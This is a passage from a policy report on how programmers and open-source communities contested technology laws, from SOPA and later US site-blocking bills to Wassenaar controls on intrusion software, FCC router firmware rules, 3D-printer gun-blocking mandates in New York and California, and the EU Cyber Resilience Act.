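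Benkler's method probably understated Google's role. Links measure what other writers chose to cite, and Google ranked only 22nd by that measure, although its petition had seven million signatures. The study also left out Facebook, Twitter, email and private meetings, where much of the lobbying and planning took place. The result suited Benkler's long-standing argument that the internet would let ordinary people influence politics. He and his colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and say the case arose under the most favourable conditions.

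Lobbying alone, however, does not easily explain the timing. Google and its allies had openly opposed SOPA for at least two months, yet on the morning of the blackout ProPublica still counted more than twice as many supporters as opponents in Congress. Some members may have had private doubts, but they declared them only when their constituents called. Many told reporters that they had heard a great deal from internet users and little from the entertainment industry. Google probably contributed more through its home page, which a huge number of people saw that day, than through its lobbyists. Wikipedia, the centre of the protest, had no sales or advertising to protect.

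The political scientist Susan Sell gives a better description in "Revenge of the 'Nerds'" (2013). She emphasises how mixed the coalition was, with engineers, academics, activists, companies and ordinary users combining against industries that had long dominated copyright policy. The engineers could explain why the blocking was dangerous, campaign groups could turn that into a call to action, and the big sites had the audience. Fortune's *The Secret Behind the SOPA Defeat* (2012) gives a less flattering explanation. Grass-roots campaigns had been part of lobbying for decades, and this one worked because nothing in the bills appealed to the average person. The campaigners also only had to block legislation, which is much easier in Congress than passing it.

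### Private agreements and blocking abroad

The companies that SOPA would have ordered to act against pirate sites took some of the same steps voluntarily. In *Chokepoints*, Tusikov (2016) argues that a small group of corporations, with quiet support from the US and other governments, carried out much of SOPA through informal agreements. Large payment firms had agreed in 2011, before SOPA appeared, to stop serving sites that sold pirated goods. In August 2012 Google began to lower the search ranking of sites with many valid copyright complaints against them, and in 2013 it joined other advertising networks in promising to keep ads off pirate sites. A site that lost its income this way could not appeal to a judge. But American access providers did not start blocking domain names, the part of the bills that had most worried engineers.

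Courts elsewhere did order blocking. In July 2011, while Congress was considering PIPA, the High Court in London told BT, Britain's largest access provider, to block a pirate site called Newzbin2. British providers had to block The Pirate Bay the following year. The EU's Court of Justice accepted such orders in 2014, as long as they did not needlessly cut people off from lawful material. Australia passed a law allowing site blocking in 2015.

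The internet still works in those countries, which weakens the most dramatic warnings of 2011. The engineers' fear of collateral damage has proved more accurate. In October 2024, Italy's anti-piracy system blocked part of Google Drive for several hours. In Spain, court orders obtained by the football league in 2025 repeatedly cut off innocent websites because they shared IP addresses with pirate streams at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of sites.

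### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Congress avoided site blocking for more than a decade. In January 2025 Zoe Lofgren, one of SOPA's leading opponents, introduced a bill to let copyright owners seek blocking orders against foreign pirate sites. A group of senators proposed their own version that summer. In September 2026 the two efforts merged into the DEFEND IP Act, with sponsors from both parties in both houses. Less than two weeks earlier, Darrell Issa, who had also fought SOPA in the House committee, had introduced a rival site-blocking bill, the American Copyright Protection Act.

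Lofgren's and Issa's bills both apply only to foreign sites, require a court order and let the provider choose the technical method, according to Van der Sar in *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*. Lofgren's bill covers access providers with at least 50,000 subscribers and public DNS services that earn more than $100 million a year, which leaves out small and volunteer-run DNS services. It also excludes companies that offer only VPNs. Issa's bill covers access providers, DNS services and VPNs once they have 100,000 monthly users in the United States. Issa's bill would also be easier to use against a site with some legitimate content. The site could qualify if it had "only limited" commercially significant use apart from piracy, whereas Lofgren's bill requires that it have none.

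Issa's bill gives providers more protection in return. Providers could not be sued for damages over the blocking, the copyright owner would have to post a bond, and a site blocked through the owner's mistake could recover up to $250,000. But Van der Sar notes in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries* that the bill does not explain how a VPN should block access "from the United States".

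EFF opposes both bills. In *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, Mullin (2026) calls site blocking a deeply flawed concept that would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Trendacosta (2026) rejects Lofgren's version too, in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill’s Name*. Neither bill appears to have had a hearing or a vote by early December 2026. Both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, but their sponsors could reintroduce them.

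## Export controls on hacking tools, 2013–2021

The next rules to alarm programmers came from human rights groups, which shared many of the programmers' worries about government spying. During the Arab Spring uprisings of 2011, activists learned that repressive governments were using Western products to watch dissidents. Human rights organisations sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya. Activists said the equipment had enabled the torture of dissidents. FinFisher, which operated in Britain and Germany, and Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold governments software that could secretly take over a phone or computer.

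### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Campaigners wanted governments to license these sales, as they license arms exports, and a forum for agreeing on such rules already existed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, named after the Dutch town where 33 states founded it in 1996, keeps common lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. By 2013 it had 41 members, including the United States, Russia and nearly all of the European Union. Members revise the lists every December and must all agree to any change. But Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) points out that the lists have no legal force of their own. Each government writes them into national law and decides for itself which exports to license.

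In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two kinds of surveillance technology to its export control list. France proposed the entry on systems that search and analyse traffic on a national network, and Britain proposed the one on "intrusion software", which officials had first called "offensive cyber tools". Privacy International, a London campaign group that had spent two years pressing for controls, cautiously welcomed both. However, its *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology* warned that the French entry was so narrow it might miss important products and that the British one was too broad.

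### What the wording covered

To count as intrusion software, a program had to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus software, or defeat a device's built-in protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter another program's normal execution so that outside instructions could run. Spyware does these things, as do many exploits, which are pieces of code that use a flaw in a program to make it behave in ways its makers did not intend.

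The negotiators listed the systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software. They left intrusion software itself off the list because antivirus companies need to send one another samples of malicious code. A police force that buys spyware gets a control system as well as the program installed on a dissident's phone, and the negotiators were aiming at the control system. But they also listed "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, technology means know-how, such as technical instructions.

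Officials who helped draft the text assured Privacy International that they did not mean to restrict exploits or reports of flaws, according to the group's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. Software that was already public, including open source, was exempt. The exemption protected tools such as Metasploit, an open-source program for testing whether an attacker could break into a network, but not researchers' unpublished work.

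Security researchers thought the Wassenaar Arrangement's definition of "intrusion software" covered much more than officials intended. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told Engadget (*Weaponizing code*, 2015) that "exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities", and that without one he could not claim that a flaw existed. Know-how for developing exploits was therefore part of his ordinary work. Some defensive products also alter how other programs run, to watch them for signs of an attack. In October 2014, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues explained these problems in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* and proposed wording that they thought would still protect dissidents. American officials thus had a detailed warning seven months before their government published its version of the rule.

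### How a bug report could need a licence

The United States normally adopts Wassenaar changes within a few months, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did not publish a draft rule for the 2013 changes until 20 May 2015. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published in the Federal Register, would have required exporters to get a licence for every country except Canada. The draft would have removed most of the usual exceptions, including the one for mass-market software, and let the bureau demand an applicant's source code. By default, the bureau would have refused licences for anything that supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the product's maker has not yet had a chance to fix.

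Business Insider's *Google is furious about proposed changes to US rules on cyberweaponry* gave the example of an American researcher who finds a flaw in a European company's product. The researcher could probably tell the company about the flaw and its cause, since the bureau had said in its official answers to questions that the controls didn't cover such information. But the company's engineers may not believe the report, or may fix the wrong thing, unless they can reproduce the attack. So the researcher writes an exploit, with notes on how it gets past the product's protections.

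Those notes could count as technology for developing intrusion software, and emailing them to Europe would be an export, so the researcher would have to apply for a licence first. The draft promised favourable treatment for "foreign commercial partners" in friendly countries, but the term meant businesses that had a contract with an American company, and an independent researcher usually has no contract with the company whose product is faulty. Since nobody has fixed the flaw, the bureau might also treat the exploit as a zero-day and refuse the licence, while a criminal who had found the same flaw could go on using it.

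Showing the notes to a foreign colleague in the same American office could require a licence too, as in the encryption disputes of the 1990s. But the researcher could publish everything online without a licence, because the export rules did not cover published technology. Publishing would have been the worst option for the product's users, because attackers would get the exploit before the company could fix the flaw.

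Supporters of the control thought this reading was mistaken, and Privacy International continued to say that nobody had intended to restrict exploits. But according to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), the bureau's own statements suggested that a researcher might need a licence to send any exploit abroad. The bureau published 32 answers to common questions, but EFF said they created more confusion than clarity. Unlike a large company, which can ask its lawyers about such a dispute, a student may respond by keeping quiet. The blog RCE Security described a student who left details out of a dissertation because the definitions were unclear, even though published research was supposed to be exempt.

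### Almost 300 comments

The bureau admitted in the draft that it did not know what effects the rule would have, and asked whether the rule would harm legitimate research. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite public comments, so the bureau could have issued a final rule immediately. Researchers would then have been fighting a rule already in force.

Almost 300 comments had arrived by the deadline of 20 July. The Federal Register (2022) summarised the main complaints. Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately. Many also expected a heavy licensing burden on transactions that improve security, and feared that the control on know-how could cripple research.

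Google (2015) expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because its engineers work in many countries and constantly discuss flaws. It thought the proposed rules could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some in-person conversations. "You should never need a license when you report a bug," two of its employees wrote, as TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls* reported. They asked for a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to a manufacturer to get it fixed. Microsoft and the security companies Symantec and FireEye also objected. Microsoft agreed that human rights defenders needed more protection but thought the rules would make it harder to defend people against surveillance.

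Google wanted the rule changed, and its estimate assumed a broad reading of unclear text. But even a much smaller number would have caused serious delays, and the bureau had no estimate of its own. The burden on big companies was large enough to get Congress's attention. Independent researchers had found the problem earlier and could explain it with an example that any politician would understand. One of the most prominent was Katie Moussouris of HackerOne, a company that helps organisations receive reports of flaws from outsiders. She told SC Media that the text would act as a "dragnet, sweeping in all the useful tools".

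No powerful American industry wanted the rule, which also gave its opponents an advantage that critics of the DMCA had lacked. The best-known spyware companies were European and were poorly placed to seek Washington's support. Parts of the government also relied on the researchers' work, and the bureau consulted government cybersecurity agencies, banks and security firms.

### Back to Wassenaar

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. It could have written a narrower American version, but many of the objections were to wording that all 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had approved and the EU was already applying. After members of Congress questioned officials, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry associations in a March 2016 letter that the United States had proposed eliminating some of the intrusion software controls and would keep negotiating over the rest.

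The other 40 members did not accept the American proposals that December. Lawmakers from both parties urged the new Trump administration to try again. Moussouris and other technical experts had joined the American delegation, and in December 2017 the members agreed on three changes:

- The entries for equipment and software now covered tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, and no longer everything that operated or communicated with it.
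- The controls on know-how no longer applied when people exchanged it for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".
- A new note excluded software that only installs updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

The second change solved most of the problem in the example. The definition of vulnerability disclosure includes reporting a flaw to whoever is responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so the researcher could now send the European company the notes on the exploit without a licence. Incident response covers exchanging necessary information with the people dealing with an attack.

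Both exclusions depended on the purpose of the exchange. A researcher who sent an exploit to a friend abroad just to study how it worked could not clearly rely on either. The exclusions also covered only know-how, although the British control list now includes software in its definition of incident response (UK government (2025)). Governments kept the right to check that the exclusions were used properly.

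### The American rule of 2021

The United States waited nearly four more years before adopting the control. On 21 October 2021 the bureau issued an interim rule with a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send hacking tools to most countries without applying for a licence.

Exporters still need a licence for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, and for most government customers in a longer list of countries that includes Israel. In countries such as China and Russia, the restriction also covers private customers, except banks, insurers, hospitals and the subsidiaries of American companies. It does not stop people from reporting flaws to private companies. An exporter cannot use ACE in any country if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool against a system without its owner's permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's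 *Information Security Controls* (2021) confirmed that published software and technology remained outside the rules.

Only 12 people and organisations commented this time. One company complained that it would have to check whether foreign researchers worked for a government before discussing flaws with them. The bureau kept the requirement, because a government could otherwise obtain the tools through a researcher who appeared independent. It delayed the rule's start until 7 March 2022 and in May issued a final version that mainly clarified definitions.

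The bureau estimated that the rule would lead to 170 new licence applications a year from all exporters, far fewer than Google had expected to make alone in 2015. It put the total cost of the paperwork at $2,520 a year. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, and the figure leaves out the time companies spend working out whether they need a licence. The law firm Steptoe (2021) thought the rule would restrict only a "small sliver" of activity but impose some compliance work on the whole industry.

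In this report's terms, the control was *rewritten*. The United States tried and failed to remove part of it in 2016, and a company that sells spyware systems to foreign governments still needs a licence in many cases. But the negotiators exempted ordinary flaw reporting, and the American rule now depends largely on the customer and the tool's purpose. Open-source developers gained less from the campaign than private researchers and security firms, because the control had never applied to published code.

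### Whether the control restrained spyware companies

The campaigners who asked for the control never expected it to end abuse. Privacy International's *International body moving to restrict export of surveillance systems* argued only that it would make spying systems harder to sell. Human Rights Watch (2015) reasonably thought licensing could work because few countries made such products and most of the producers were in Europe, so a handful of governments could block a large share of the sales. Without a licence requirement, officials had little power to stop a sale even when they knew the customer jailed journalists.

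The results in Europe were disappointing. The EU had listed intrusion software since 2015, but Hinck noted in 2018 that reports of sales to Middle Eastern dictators had continued. In a joint analysis published by Reporters Without Borders (2021), human rights groups reported that FinFisher's software had been used against Turkey's main opposition party and found in Myanmar. The groups also criticised European companies for selling facial recognition systems and cameras to China, but the 2013 entries did not cover those products, so those sales are weak evidence of whether the control worked.

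Governments can also approve sales under a licence requirement. Italy gave Hacking Team a general licence to sell to dozens of countries and withdrew it only in 2016, after hackers published the company's emails. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but automatically adopts its lists, and Israeli officials approved exports of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group. In early 2016 Israel tried to define intrusion software more strictly, but a few months later it greatly reduced its licence requirements.

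The control did give prosecutors a rule to enforce. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of FinFisher, which was insolvent by then, with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence. Although spyware sales continued, the control may also have prevented some. Investigators usually learn about spyware by finding it on a victim's phone, so they seldom hear about sales that officials refused or companies never attempted.

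The EU passed wider rules on surveillance exports in 2021, after nearly a decade of negotiation. Human Rights Watch (2021) called the improvements "so fragile" that only rigorous enforcement would keep European technology away from abusive governments. Amnesty International's *New EU Dual Use Regulation agreement 'a missed opportunity'* (2021) blamed member states and industry groups for resisting stronger obligations.

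The American rule could do little about companies such as FinFisher and NSO, because it applied mainly to exports from the United States. In November 2021, two weeks after publishing the rule, the Commerce Department used a different power to put NSO on a trade blacklist, so American firms needed a licence to supply it with technology. Researchers had little reason to object, because the blacklist named particular companies and no one had to define an exploit.

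## Rules that lock firmware: Wi-Fi routers and 3D printers

In the summer of 2015, while security researchers were fighting the draft export rule on hacking tools, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) alarmed people who install their own software on Wi-Fi routers. The FCC regulates radio and must approve a router model before anyone can sell it in the United States. It wanted transmitters to stay within their legal limits and had no particular objection to open source. But it made manufacturers responsible for enforcing those limits, and one of the largest decided that the easiest way to comply was to block all software except its own.

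### Why regulators care about router software

Most routers contain a radio that could transmit on more frequencies, and at higher power, than any one country permits. CommLawBlog (2016) explains that building a separate model for each country's rules would be very difficult for manufacturers. They usually build one model and use software to apply the local limits, often through a country setting. An owner in the United States who sets the router to another country may get a stronger signal and cause interference for the neighbours.

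Some American airports have weather radars that operate around 5.6 GHz and warn pilots of sudden wind changes near the runway. Wi-Fi equipment may share those frequencies only if it detects radar pulses and moves to another channel, a function called dynamic frequency selection. From 2009 the FCC traced interference with several of these radars to 5 GHz transmitters, many of them run by small wireless internet providers. Some operators had switched off radar detection. The FCC's *U-NII Device Security* (U-NII is the agency's name for unlicensed 5 GHz equipment) lists this function among the settings that matter, along with frequency, power, antenna type and country code.

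People usually replace a router's firmware for other reasons. OpenWrt and DD-WRT, the best-known replacements, grew out of code that Linksys published for a popular router in 2003. According to LibrePlanet's *Save WiFi letter language*, people use such firmware to set up guest networks, run a web server at home or connect household devices. It can also keep an old router secure when the manufacturer doesn't, and EFF complained that manufacturers have a bad record of delivering updates.

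A manufacturer could in principle lock only the radio, but on many models one processor runs everything, and the radio's driver comes in the same package as the rest of the firmware. To separate them, the manufacturer would have to work with its chip supplier, perhaps redesign the hardware, and then convince the FCC that the limits held whatever else the owner installed. Locking the whole router takes only a start-up program that rejects any firmware without the manufacturer's digital signature. Few customers replace their firmware, so a company selling cheap routers loses little by locking them. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in its comments that the FCC itself had acknowledged that blocking every modification would be an expedient way to comply (CDT, 2015).

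### The guidance that named DD-WRT

The FCC's new rules for the 5 GHz band, adopted in 2014, mostly loosened limits on Wi-Fi, allowing higher power and outdoor use in part of the band. In return, the FCC required manufacturers to secure the software of all 5 GHz devices against modification, so that they would keep operating as approved. The rules took effect on 2 June 2014 (FCC, 2014), but manufacturers had a transition period before the security requirement applied to new models. Equipment already installed was permanently exempt.

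The trouble came from a March 2015 guidance document, which listed what manufacturers should explain when they applied for approval. One question was how a device was "protected from 'flashing' and the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT". FCC officials replied that people had to read the question in the context of the rules, according to the prpl Foundation (2015), an industry group that supported open firmware. But an engineer who wanted quick approval had an obvious reason to answer that nobody could install DD-WRT at all.

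That summer the FCC proposed to extend the security requirement from 5 GHz equipment to radio devices in general. The proposal mentioned only power and frequency settings. Its critics expected manufacturers to respond with the same complete lock on a much wider range of products.

### Save WiFi and a counter-proposal

Free-software groups and a small computer seller, ThinkPenguin, started a campaign called Save WiFi and suggested wording for comments to the FCC. More than 1,000 people commented through EFF's website. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, objected that the rule would also limit manufacturers' own use of "copylefted" code. Copyleft licences let a company use a program in its products if it gives its customers the same freedoms. A manufacturer that locked its firmware might break that condition and have to give up software that much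 of the industry relied on.

Dave Täht, who worked on reducing delays in home networks, and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors, suggested that the FCC instead require manufacturers to publish the complete source code of the radio's driver and firmware, keep it up to date and fix security flaws promptly. More than 260 other experts signed their letter, according to Help Net Security's *Global Internet experts reveal plan for more secure, reliable Wi-Fi routers*. The signatories cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal, then only weeks old, to argue that regulators should want code that outsiders can inspect.

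The letter correctly said that a locked router can be insecure and impossible for its owner to repair. Its proposal addressed the FCC's original worry less fully, because publishing a driver does not stop somebody from editing out the radar detection. The proposal would also have required much more of manufacturers than the FCC had asked of them, so they had little reason to support it. The FCC did not adopt it.

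The FCC accepted the complaint about DD-WRT. In a statement reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Securing RF Devices Amid Changing Technology*, it said neither the existing nor the proposed rules required manufacturers to block third-party firmware. In November 2015 it revised the guidance, dropping the reference to DD-WRT and asking only about changes that would take a device outside its approved limits. According to Allen's *FCC Speaks Out Regarding Router Hacking Laws*, Julius Knapp, the FCC's chief engineer, admitted that the old question had caused "a fair bit of confusion". A 2017 order from the same proceeding dealt with matters such as labelling and imports and does not appear to have adopted the general software rule.

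### TP-Link's lock and the settlement of 2016

Even after the clarification, locking the firmware was still the cheapest way for manufacturers to comply. Early in 2016 a representative of TP-Link, one of the largest router manufacturers, told campaigners that it would lock all its future routers because of the FCC's rules, according to LibrePlanet's *Save WiFi/Individual Comments*. The organisers had predicted this for months, but their page names four people, including Täht, who no longer had the time or money to keep going. The Save Wifi coalition's *Save Wifi Round #2*, an appeal for $110,000 to continue the campaign, shows $4,223 from 47 donations.

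An unrelated FCC investigation helped open-source firmware developers. The FCC had found that several TP-Link routers let users exceed the approved power on certain channels in the 2.4 GHz band by changing the country setting. On 1 August 2016 TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 and to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install other firmware, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. The firmware commitment had nothing to do with the violation, and the rules that had prompted the firmware lock applied to a different band, according to Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016). SpeedGuide reported that Travis LeBlanc, the FCC's head of enforcement, said users were "free to customize their routers" apart from the radio settings.

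According to Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers*, the settlement required TP-Link to investigate ways of securing its 5 GHz routers that would still permit third-party firmware. EFF welcomed the settlement as a repair of the FCC's own mistake but overstated this duty, saying TP-Link would have to let customers install such firmware. The settlement applied only to TP-Link, and the FCC's rules still did not require any manufacturer to keep its routers open.

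Asus said it would keep supporting people who modified its routers. Linksys advertised its WRT models to these customers, and it worked with its chip supplier and OpenWrt developers to protect the radio settings on those models separately from the rest of the firmware. It planned to lock its other models. The WRT work showed that a manufacturer could comply without a complete lock if it saw a market for open routers. OpenWrt also runs on many later TP-Link models. Nobody seems to have counted the models that were locked because of the 2014 rules, and some manufacturers would have added locks anyway to keep out malicious firmware. In 2024 the OpenWrt project and the Software Freedom Conservancy released their own router, the OpenWrt One, designed so that its owner could always replace the software.

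The FCC therefore kept the 5 GHz rule and rewrote the guidance. Within a few months, developers had won the argument about what the FCC meant, but manufacturers still decided whether replacement firmware would run.

### Europe's unfinished radio rule

The EU's 2014 Radio Equipment Directive contains a similar provision. Article 3(3)(i) requires equipment to accept new software only where somebody has demonstrated that the hardware and software comply in combination. This would be a heavy burden for a volunteer project such as OpenWrt, which supports well over a thousand devices and would need evidence for each. But the article applies only to classes of equipment that the European Commission has named, and for more than ten years the Commission named none.

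The FSFE has campaigned to keep it that way. It commissioned a study from a German lawyer, Till Jaeger, who concluded that the article conflicts with version 3 of the GPL, a widely used copyleft licence, and probably with version 2, which covers Linux. Version 3 requires a company that sells a consumer device to tell buyers how to install modified versions of the GPL software in it, which a manufacturer could not do if the device had to reject them. Manufacturers might then have to stop using Linux in routers or risk infringing copyright. ZVEI, the German electronics industry association, argued that the question concerned only the few devices whose radio settings can be changed by software. A definition that narrow might spare ordinary routers, depending on how the Commission treated Wi-Fi drivers.

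In April 2025 the European Commission asked for evidence on activating the article, with a regulation planned for the second quarter of 2026 (*Activation of EU rules on radio equipment for reconfigurable radio systems*, 2025). In March 2026, IARU Region 1, which represents amateur radio operators, still expected the Commission to keep to that timetable (IARU Region 1, 2026). There is no sign that the Commission had adopted the regulation by early December 2026, so it is too early to give this case an outcome.

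### The American ban on new foreign-made routers

On 23 March 2026 the FCC added all foreign-made consumer routers to its list of equipment that threatens national security. The FCC will not approve new models, though companies can keep selling models it has already approved. The ban covers routers produced in any foreign country, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026) explains that "production" includes any major stage of development or manufacture.

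It also generally prohibits changes to approved models, including software changes, which would have cut off security updates. The FCC therefore issued a waiver the same day for updates that protect consumers, such as security fixes, according to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The waiver originally ran until 1 March 2027. The FCC extended and expanded it on 8 May, according to a source list on the website Modern Signal.

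None of this expressly covers firmware that owners install themselves. The restrictions apply to the companies that hold the approvals, so someone who puts OpenWrt on an old router does not seem to break them. If official updates stopped, OpenWrt might be the only source of security fixes for millions of routers, but it would not help those with locked firmware. The ban could hurt open firmware more by limiting the supply of new hardware. The OpenWrt One comes from a Chinese manufacturer, and a successor from the same factory would need an approval that the FCC no longer gives.

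### Printers that refuse to make guns

The FCC could tolerate OpenWrt as long as the router's radio stayed within the agency's limits. Several American states have since proposed a rule for 3D printers that is much harder to reconcile with open firmware. It would require printers to detect gun parts and block their printing, so firmware that prints whatever its owner asks for would defeat the rule's purpose.

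3D printing starts with a file that describes an object's shape. A program called a slicer cuts the shape into thin layers and turns them into a list of movements, which the printer's firmware carries out. Much of this software is open source. Home 3D printing largely grew out of RepRap, a project that began in Britain in 2005 to design a printer anyone could copy, and many printers still run open firmware such as Marlin. The firmware receives only movements and temperatures, so it would have to reconstruct the shape from them to recognise a gun part.

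Supporters of the bills pointed to a rapid increase in untraceable weapons. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored California's bill, reported that police recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. Federal figures quoted by PBS show about 1,600 privately made guns recovered from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but do not separate printed guns from those assembled from kits. Everytown also says that the technology to block the printing of guns already exists.

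Most of the objections concern whether software can tell a gun part from anything else. It can match a file against a library of known designs, but a user can change the shape slightly or cut it into pieces. If the software looks for general resemblance instead, it will block harmless objects. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a hand drill, which looks rather like a pistol. If the software lets drills through, people will design guns that look like drills. A filter could still stop a teenager who downloads and prints a popular design, and two of the cases on Everytown's list involved teenagers. It would probably do little against a gang willing to buy an older printer or install different firmware.

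Washington's bill was the most demanding. Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers* reports that it required blocking software that a user with "significant technical skill" could not defeat, and that sellers would face up to five years in prison and a $15,000 fine. Adafruit, a New York company that sells electronics to hobbyists, calculated that Washington, New York and California together had 20% of the US population and 24% of its economy. Tom's Hardware wrote that manufacturers might therefore not make separate models for the rest of the country.

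### New York acts first

New York passed its law in May 2026 as part of the state budget. It bans selling or delivering a 3D printer without blocking technology, and also covers computer-controlled machines that cut objects out of solid material. A gun industry company that breaks the ban faces a penalty of $5,000 for each product, according to the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026). Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences can ask the attorney general for permission to buy an unrestricted machine.

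The legislature left experts to decide what blocking technology must do. A working group has up to a year to recommend standards, officials then have up to nine months to write the rules, and the ban begins a year after that. If each step takes all the time allowed, the ban will begin in about 2029. But if the group finds blocking technologically infeasible, the state does not have to issue rules until that finding changes, according to the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026).

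Hundreds of EFF's supporters and 3D-printing enthusiasts wrote to their representatives. The law still passed, but EFF credits the outcry with some changes. The legislature dropped a requirement that buyers collect every machine in person. It also reduced the crime of sharing gun files from a felony to a misdemeanour and protected people who reasonably believe the recipient will not print a gun. EFF noted that the law does not clearly give the same protection to someone who possesses the files and intends to share them.

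Adafruit proposed removing the file-scanning requirement and limiting the liability of shops, schools and libraries. It compared the requirement to making table saws scan wood for weapon shapes. According to Techdirt's *New York’s New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful*, Adafruit also complained that the open-source 3D-printing community probably did not know about the bill and that the groups that should have helped had ignored it. Unlike the router developers of 2015, the 3D-printing community faced a technical clause in a state budget, where it is easy to miss.

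### How California's mandate became conditional

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 2047 in the California Assembly in February 2026. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June version of the bill. It would require the state's Department of Justice to publish standards for software that blocks the printing of guns by September 2028, and would ban the sale of 3D printers that don't meet them from December 2029. It would also make it a crime to disable the blocking software with intent to make guns.

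That version offered manufacturers two main designs. They could put the detection program in the printer's firmware, or put it in the slicer and make the printer reject instructions from any other slicer. Either would have shut out ordinary open-source software. The bill also allowed a third kind of design, compatible with open source, if it was at least as hard to defeat. EFF called this concession ineffective because an open-source program would qualify only if it contained approved blocking software. Users who can edit a program can delete its blocking software, so it is hard to see how an open design could have been as hard to defeat.

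EFF also thought the biggest printer companies would gain from the bill, since it gave them a legal reason to tie customers to their own software. As concessions, legislators exempted printers made for film studios and stopped expecting the software to block skilled users. It only had to make foreseeable evasion much less likely.

The committee's lawyers reached no firm answer on whether the bill might violate the First Amendment. They cited the encryption and DVD cases along with the Third Circuit's 2026 decision on New Jersey's ban on distributing gun files. That court held that code is inherently functional, so anyone seeking constitutional protection for it must show that it expresses something. This standard is less favorable to code than the one in *Junger*, and firmware that controls a motor would have difficulty meeting it.

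David Tobin, who led the campaign against the bill, told Fabbaloo that dozens of people testified against it at a later hearing and the committee approved it anyway (*California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*). But the August amendments removed the fixed deadlines and no longer made it a crime to disable the software. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the amended bill on 26 September 2026.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the Department of Justice to check every three months from July 2027 whether ASTM International, a private standards organisation, has published a standard for blocking technology. If ASTM has published one that shows blocking is feasible, the department has two years to issue its own requirements, and the sales ban starts a year later. If ASTM has published no such standard by July 2029, the department can stop checking.

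Stevenson argues that blocking cannot work, so ASTM will never publish a standard and the law is "effectively neutered". That conclusion is too confident, because a standard does not have to guarantee perfect detection, and companies that sell detection software have a good reason to help write one. The final text lacks the June version's exemption for people reselling old printers. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, says that existing machines are exempt. Owners can keep using them, but once a ban began, it would apply to anyone who sold one without blocking technology, unless the department made an exception.

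California rewrote its bill, while New York kept its own with smaller changes. In both states the result now depends on what experts consider feasible. EFF worries that New York's working group does not have to meet in public and could favour manufacturers. Manufacturers can afford to send staff to such meetings for years, whereas the Save WiFi campaign had trouble keeping four people.

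## Open-source exemptions: the Cyber Resilience Act and age checks in operating systems

Legislators who want 3D printers to block gun printing have a reason to distrust open firmware, because its users can remove the block. Legislators had no similar objection to open source when they wrote the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which was aimed at companies that sell insecure cameras, or California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which was aimed at Apple, Google and Microsoft. But the definitions in both laws also covered volunteers who give software away. Both laws now leave most of those volunteers alone.

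### Europe's security rules

The European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022 because manufacturers were selling connected devices with known security flaws and often stopped updating them soon afterwards. The act covers "products with digital elements", meaning almost any hardware or software that connects to another device or a network. Manufacturers must assess the risks of each product, sell it with secure settings and no known exploitable flaws, keep a list of its software components, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

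The Commission meant to spare hobbyists. Its draft said the act should not cover open-source software supplied outside a "commercial activity". But it put this in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that introduce an EU law, and added that charging for technical support could count as commercial. Many projects fall between a hobby and a business. A programmer may give a program away and do paid consulting for firms that use it, and a foundation may rely on membership fees from companies. The draft did not make clear whether either would have a manufacturer's duties.

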